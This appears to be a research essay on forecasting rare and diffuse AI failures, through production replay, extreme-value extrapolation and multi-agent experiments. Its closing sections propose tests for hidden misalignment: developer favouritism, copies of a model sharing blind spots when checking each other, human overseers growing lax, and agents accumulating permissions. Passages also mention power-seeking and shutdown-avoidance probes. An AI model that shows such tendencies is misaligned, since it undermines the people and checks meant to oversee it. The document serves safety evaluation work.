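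Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as browsers and code editors, are harder to replay. An unreleased agent with access to live systems could do the damage that the test is supposed to predict. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A grader then tried to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated session, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. It chose wrongly in 11.6% of pairs at first, and in 49.5% once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code and records of past tool use.

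### Replay with public data

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT transcripts. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran about 100,000 WildChat conversations through five OpenAI models and compared the resulting misbehavior rates with those in real traffic. The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11.

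That accuracy is enough to separate common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour, since the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, but it is much less useful for choosing between similar models. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on WildChat identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Forecast errors were also about 37 times as large for behaviour connected with tools and long tasks as for other behaviour. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages.

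Public data allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat conversations to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses artificial conversations to test for serious misbehaviour such as deception. The two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97). This could mean that ordinary chats reveal a model's tendency to serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest a more cautious explanation, that both scores mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts. If so, a good score on either would be weak evidence that a model avoids other kinds of failure.

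### Extrapolating to rarer behaviour

OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure anything that happens less often than about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs in one conversation in ten million has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures by extrapolation. Because a model's answers vary, a request that nearly always gets an acceptable reply might get a bad one once in a thousand attempts. The researchers call the probability of a bad reply the request's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many replies to the same request, or calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. They can then rank requests by risk even if none has yet produced a bad reply.

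The more requests a model receives, the riskier the riskiest one is likely to be. To forecast how risky, the researchers convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which is higher for riskier requests. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, suggests that the highest scores should lie close to a straight line:

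ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in a test set. One request in n exceeds the score at which S is 1/n. Substituting 1/n for S and solving for ψ gives

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a,

and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns the score back into a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the tenth-riskiest has a 0.0001 probability of getting a bad reply and the riskiest has a 0.001 probability. Their scores are −2.22 and −1.93, and they mark roughly the top 1% and the top 0.1%. A line through these two points has a = −8.0 and b = −22.4. For 100,000 requests, the formula gives a score of −1.36, which is a probability of about 0.02. The riskiest request in actual use would then get a bad reply about one time in 50, compared with one time in 1,000 for the riskiest request in the test.

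The researchers checked such forecasts against sets of up to 90,000 requests. In the main experiments, the forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 requests to predict 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumes the scores follow a normal curve.

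However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must typically have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even errors this large might matter little in practice.

Jones and colleagues also applied the method to alignment. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants with different jobs and personalities, then asked multiple-choice questions with one answer that showed a bad tendency, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad answer was off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when none of the tested instructions had made the bad answer the more likely one. Developers need the forecast most in those cases, because they have had no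 warning from testing. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what an agent does.

The line's accuracy depends on the test set. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models. The paper shows that forecasts can be too low when real use includes a rare, risky kind of request that the test set lacks, because the line then describes only the common kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its highest scores follow the line. In a game where a model had to guard a password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60.

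Researchers can also make rare failures more common in a test and then correct the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweighting the results to estimate how often the original would fail. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues move step by step towards prompts that cause worse behaviour while tracking how probable those prompts are. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, so they don't treat the results as estimates of how often failures occur in real use.

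### Why these methods miss diffuse failures

Replay and extrapolation both start from a yes-or-no verdict on a single reply, so, like other per-output evaluations, they can't detect diffuse failures. Replay would forecast a rate of zero for such a failure. Extrapolation would have no scores to fit a line to, because every request's elicitation probability would also be zero. These methods can find rare failures that nobody has seen yet, but they would miss a diffuse failure even if it occurred in half of all conversations.

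None of OpenAI's 20 categories would detect that a model had become slightly more enthusiastic about every user's business plan. Adding a category for this wouldn't help much if its grader still scored one reply at a time.

Replay doesn't require such a grader, though. Researchers could run the same conversations through the old and new models and compare how often each praises a business plan, how long its answers are or which words it uses most. If the old model praises 50% of plans and the new one 52%, about 9,800 replies from each would be enough to detect the difference with 80% power. If one conversation in a hundred concerned a business plan, researchers would need to sample about 980,000 conversations, which OpenAI could do. OpenAI notes that replay could estimate any property of a model in use, so the main obstacle is deciding what to compare.

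Replay stops after one reply, so it can't show how people change. In preliminary experiments, the team simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement. Even in a long simulated conversation, the simulated user's beliefs might not change as a real person's would.

### When every user has their own agent

Some failures appear only in the combined results of a group of agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single agent serving several users with a team in which each user has a separate agent, across 77 scenarios and five models. The users want different things and share a limited resource, such as a computing budget, a queue for software changes or a clinic's calendar.

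The table shows the results for two Claude models when the agents in a team could message each other. For the budget and the queue, it gives the value of the completed work as a share of the highest possible value. For the clinic, it gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
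|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, with information spread over several calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. A single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

Some of these failures would be hard to see in any one agent's behaviour. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. An agent that waits for the others produces no bad output to flag. In the clinic, Sonnet 5's agents often offered urgent patients a place on the waiting list or self-care advice. Someone reading one such conversation might find the offer reasonable, but too many patients missed their deadlines.

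A more visible failure was that in 65% to 77% of the group bookings, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the special request. The comparison also favours the single agent, which had everyone's information in one place, so separate loyalties don't explain the whole gap. When each clinic patient gave all the information in one call, teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra did about as well as the single agent (89.6% against 89.9%).

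The researchers could also fix the failures once they understood them. Three extra instructions, including one to book every urgent patient before ending the call, raised the success rate of Opus 5's clinic teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. But each setting needed a different fix, and agents that meet by chance in ordinary use may have nobody to give them shared instructions.

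Similarity between agents can also reduce what a group achieves. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between options and could complete at most eight jobs together. When all nine agents of OpenAI's Sol model received the same arbitrary number in their prompts, groups completed 5.12 jobs on average. When each agent received a different number, they completed 7.25. The overall split of choices hardly changed, with 160 of 216 requests going to the same option in one case and 158 in the other, but the choices were distributed differently among the groups. A researcher who pooled all the agents' answers and compared only the percentages would have seen almost no difference.

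### Alignment tests based on the harm studies

The methods for studying stereotypes, homogenization and belief drift could also reveal diffuse alignment failures. The table gives one possible test for each.

| Method | Equivalent alignment test | Sign of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual sampling | Have a model review the same product thousands of times, naming either its own developer or a competitor as the maker | Higher average ratings for the developer |
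| Comparing texts | Have many copies of a model check the same documents for flaws | The copies miss the same flaws more often than human reviewers do |
| Laboratory experiments | Randomly assign people to read 0, 20, 40 or 60 of a model's reports, then have them look for planted errors in its next one | People who have read more reports find fewer errors |
| Long trials and panels | Randomly assign software projects to different models for several months | One model's projects end up worse, although reviewers approved each change |
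| Conversation logs | Link an agent's actions across tasks and add up the permissions it has obtained | The total grows faster than the tasks require |
| Tracing a fault to training | Train a second copy of a model without the suspected reward | The pattern disappears |
| Group outcomes | Compare a team of agents with a single agent that serves everyone | The team achieves less with the same resources |

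The test with product reviews is probably the easiest to run, because researchers don't have to decide what rating the product deserves, only that the maker's name shouldn't affect it. CrowdStrike's comparison of code written for Tibetan and other customers already works this way. But researchers have to guess which detail matters. For example, a model that favoured its developer would pass a test that varied only the user's gender.

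Shared mistakes matter because companies may use several copies of a model to check one another's work. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss one flaw in a thousand, but if they are copies that always make the same mistakes, all three will miss one in ten. Testing reviewers one at a time can't show whether they share mistakes, because each would have the same 10% error rate either way.

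The experiment with reports measures whether people become worse at supervising a model as they get used to it. The researchers plant errors in the reports, so they know which ones people should catch. A developer could learn that its staff had stopped checking reports even if every report was accurate enough to pass review. As in other dose-response experiments, people assigned fewer reports should fill the remaining time with unrelated reading.

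Long trials come closest to measuring the slow decline that Christiano describes, because they assess the state of a whole project instead of each step. They are also expensive, because detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in the quality of finished projects would take about 175 projects per model. Teams whose projects were going badly might drop out, which could hide the effect.

Adding up the permissions an agent obtains takes less work, since companies already keep records of what their agents do. Each request for access might be sensible by itself, so the total should be compared with a baseline, such as the access human employees obtain for similar work.

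Training a second copy of a large model costs far more than any of the other tests, and only the developer can do it. Training a smaller version would cost less, but a pattern that appears in a large model may not appear in a small one.

All of these tests require an outcome that people can judge, at least in hindsight. Reviewers can tell whether a program works or whether they missed a planted error, but they may not be able to tell whether ten years of AI advice on economic policy left a country better off than it would otherwise have been. In such cases, retraining can't correct the average because nobody knows which way it is wrong.
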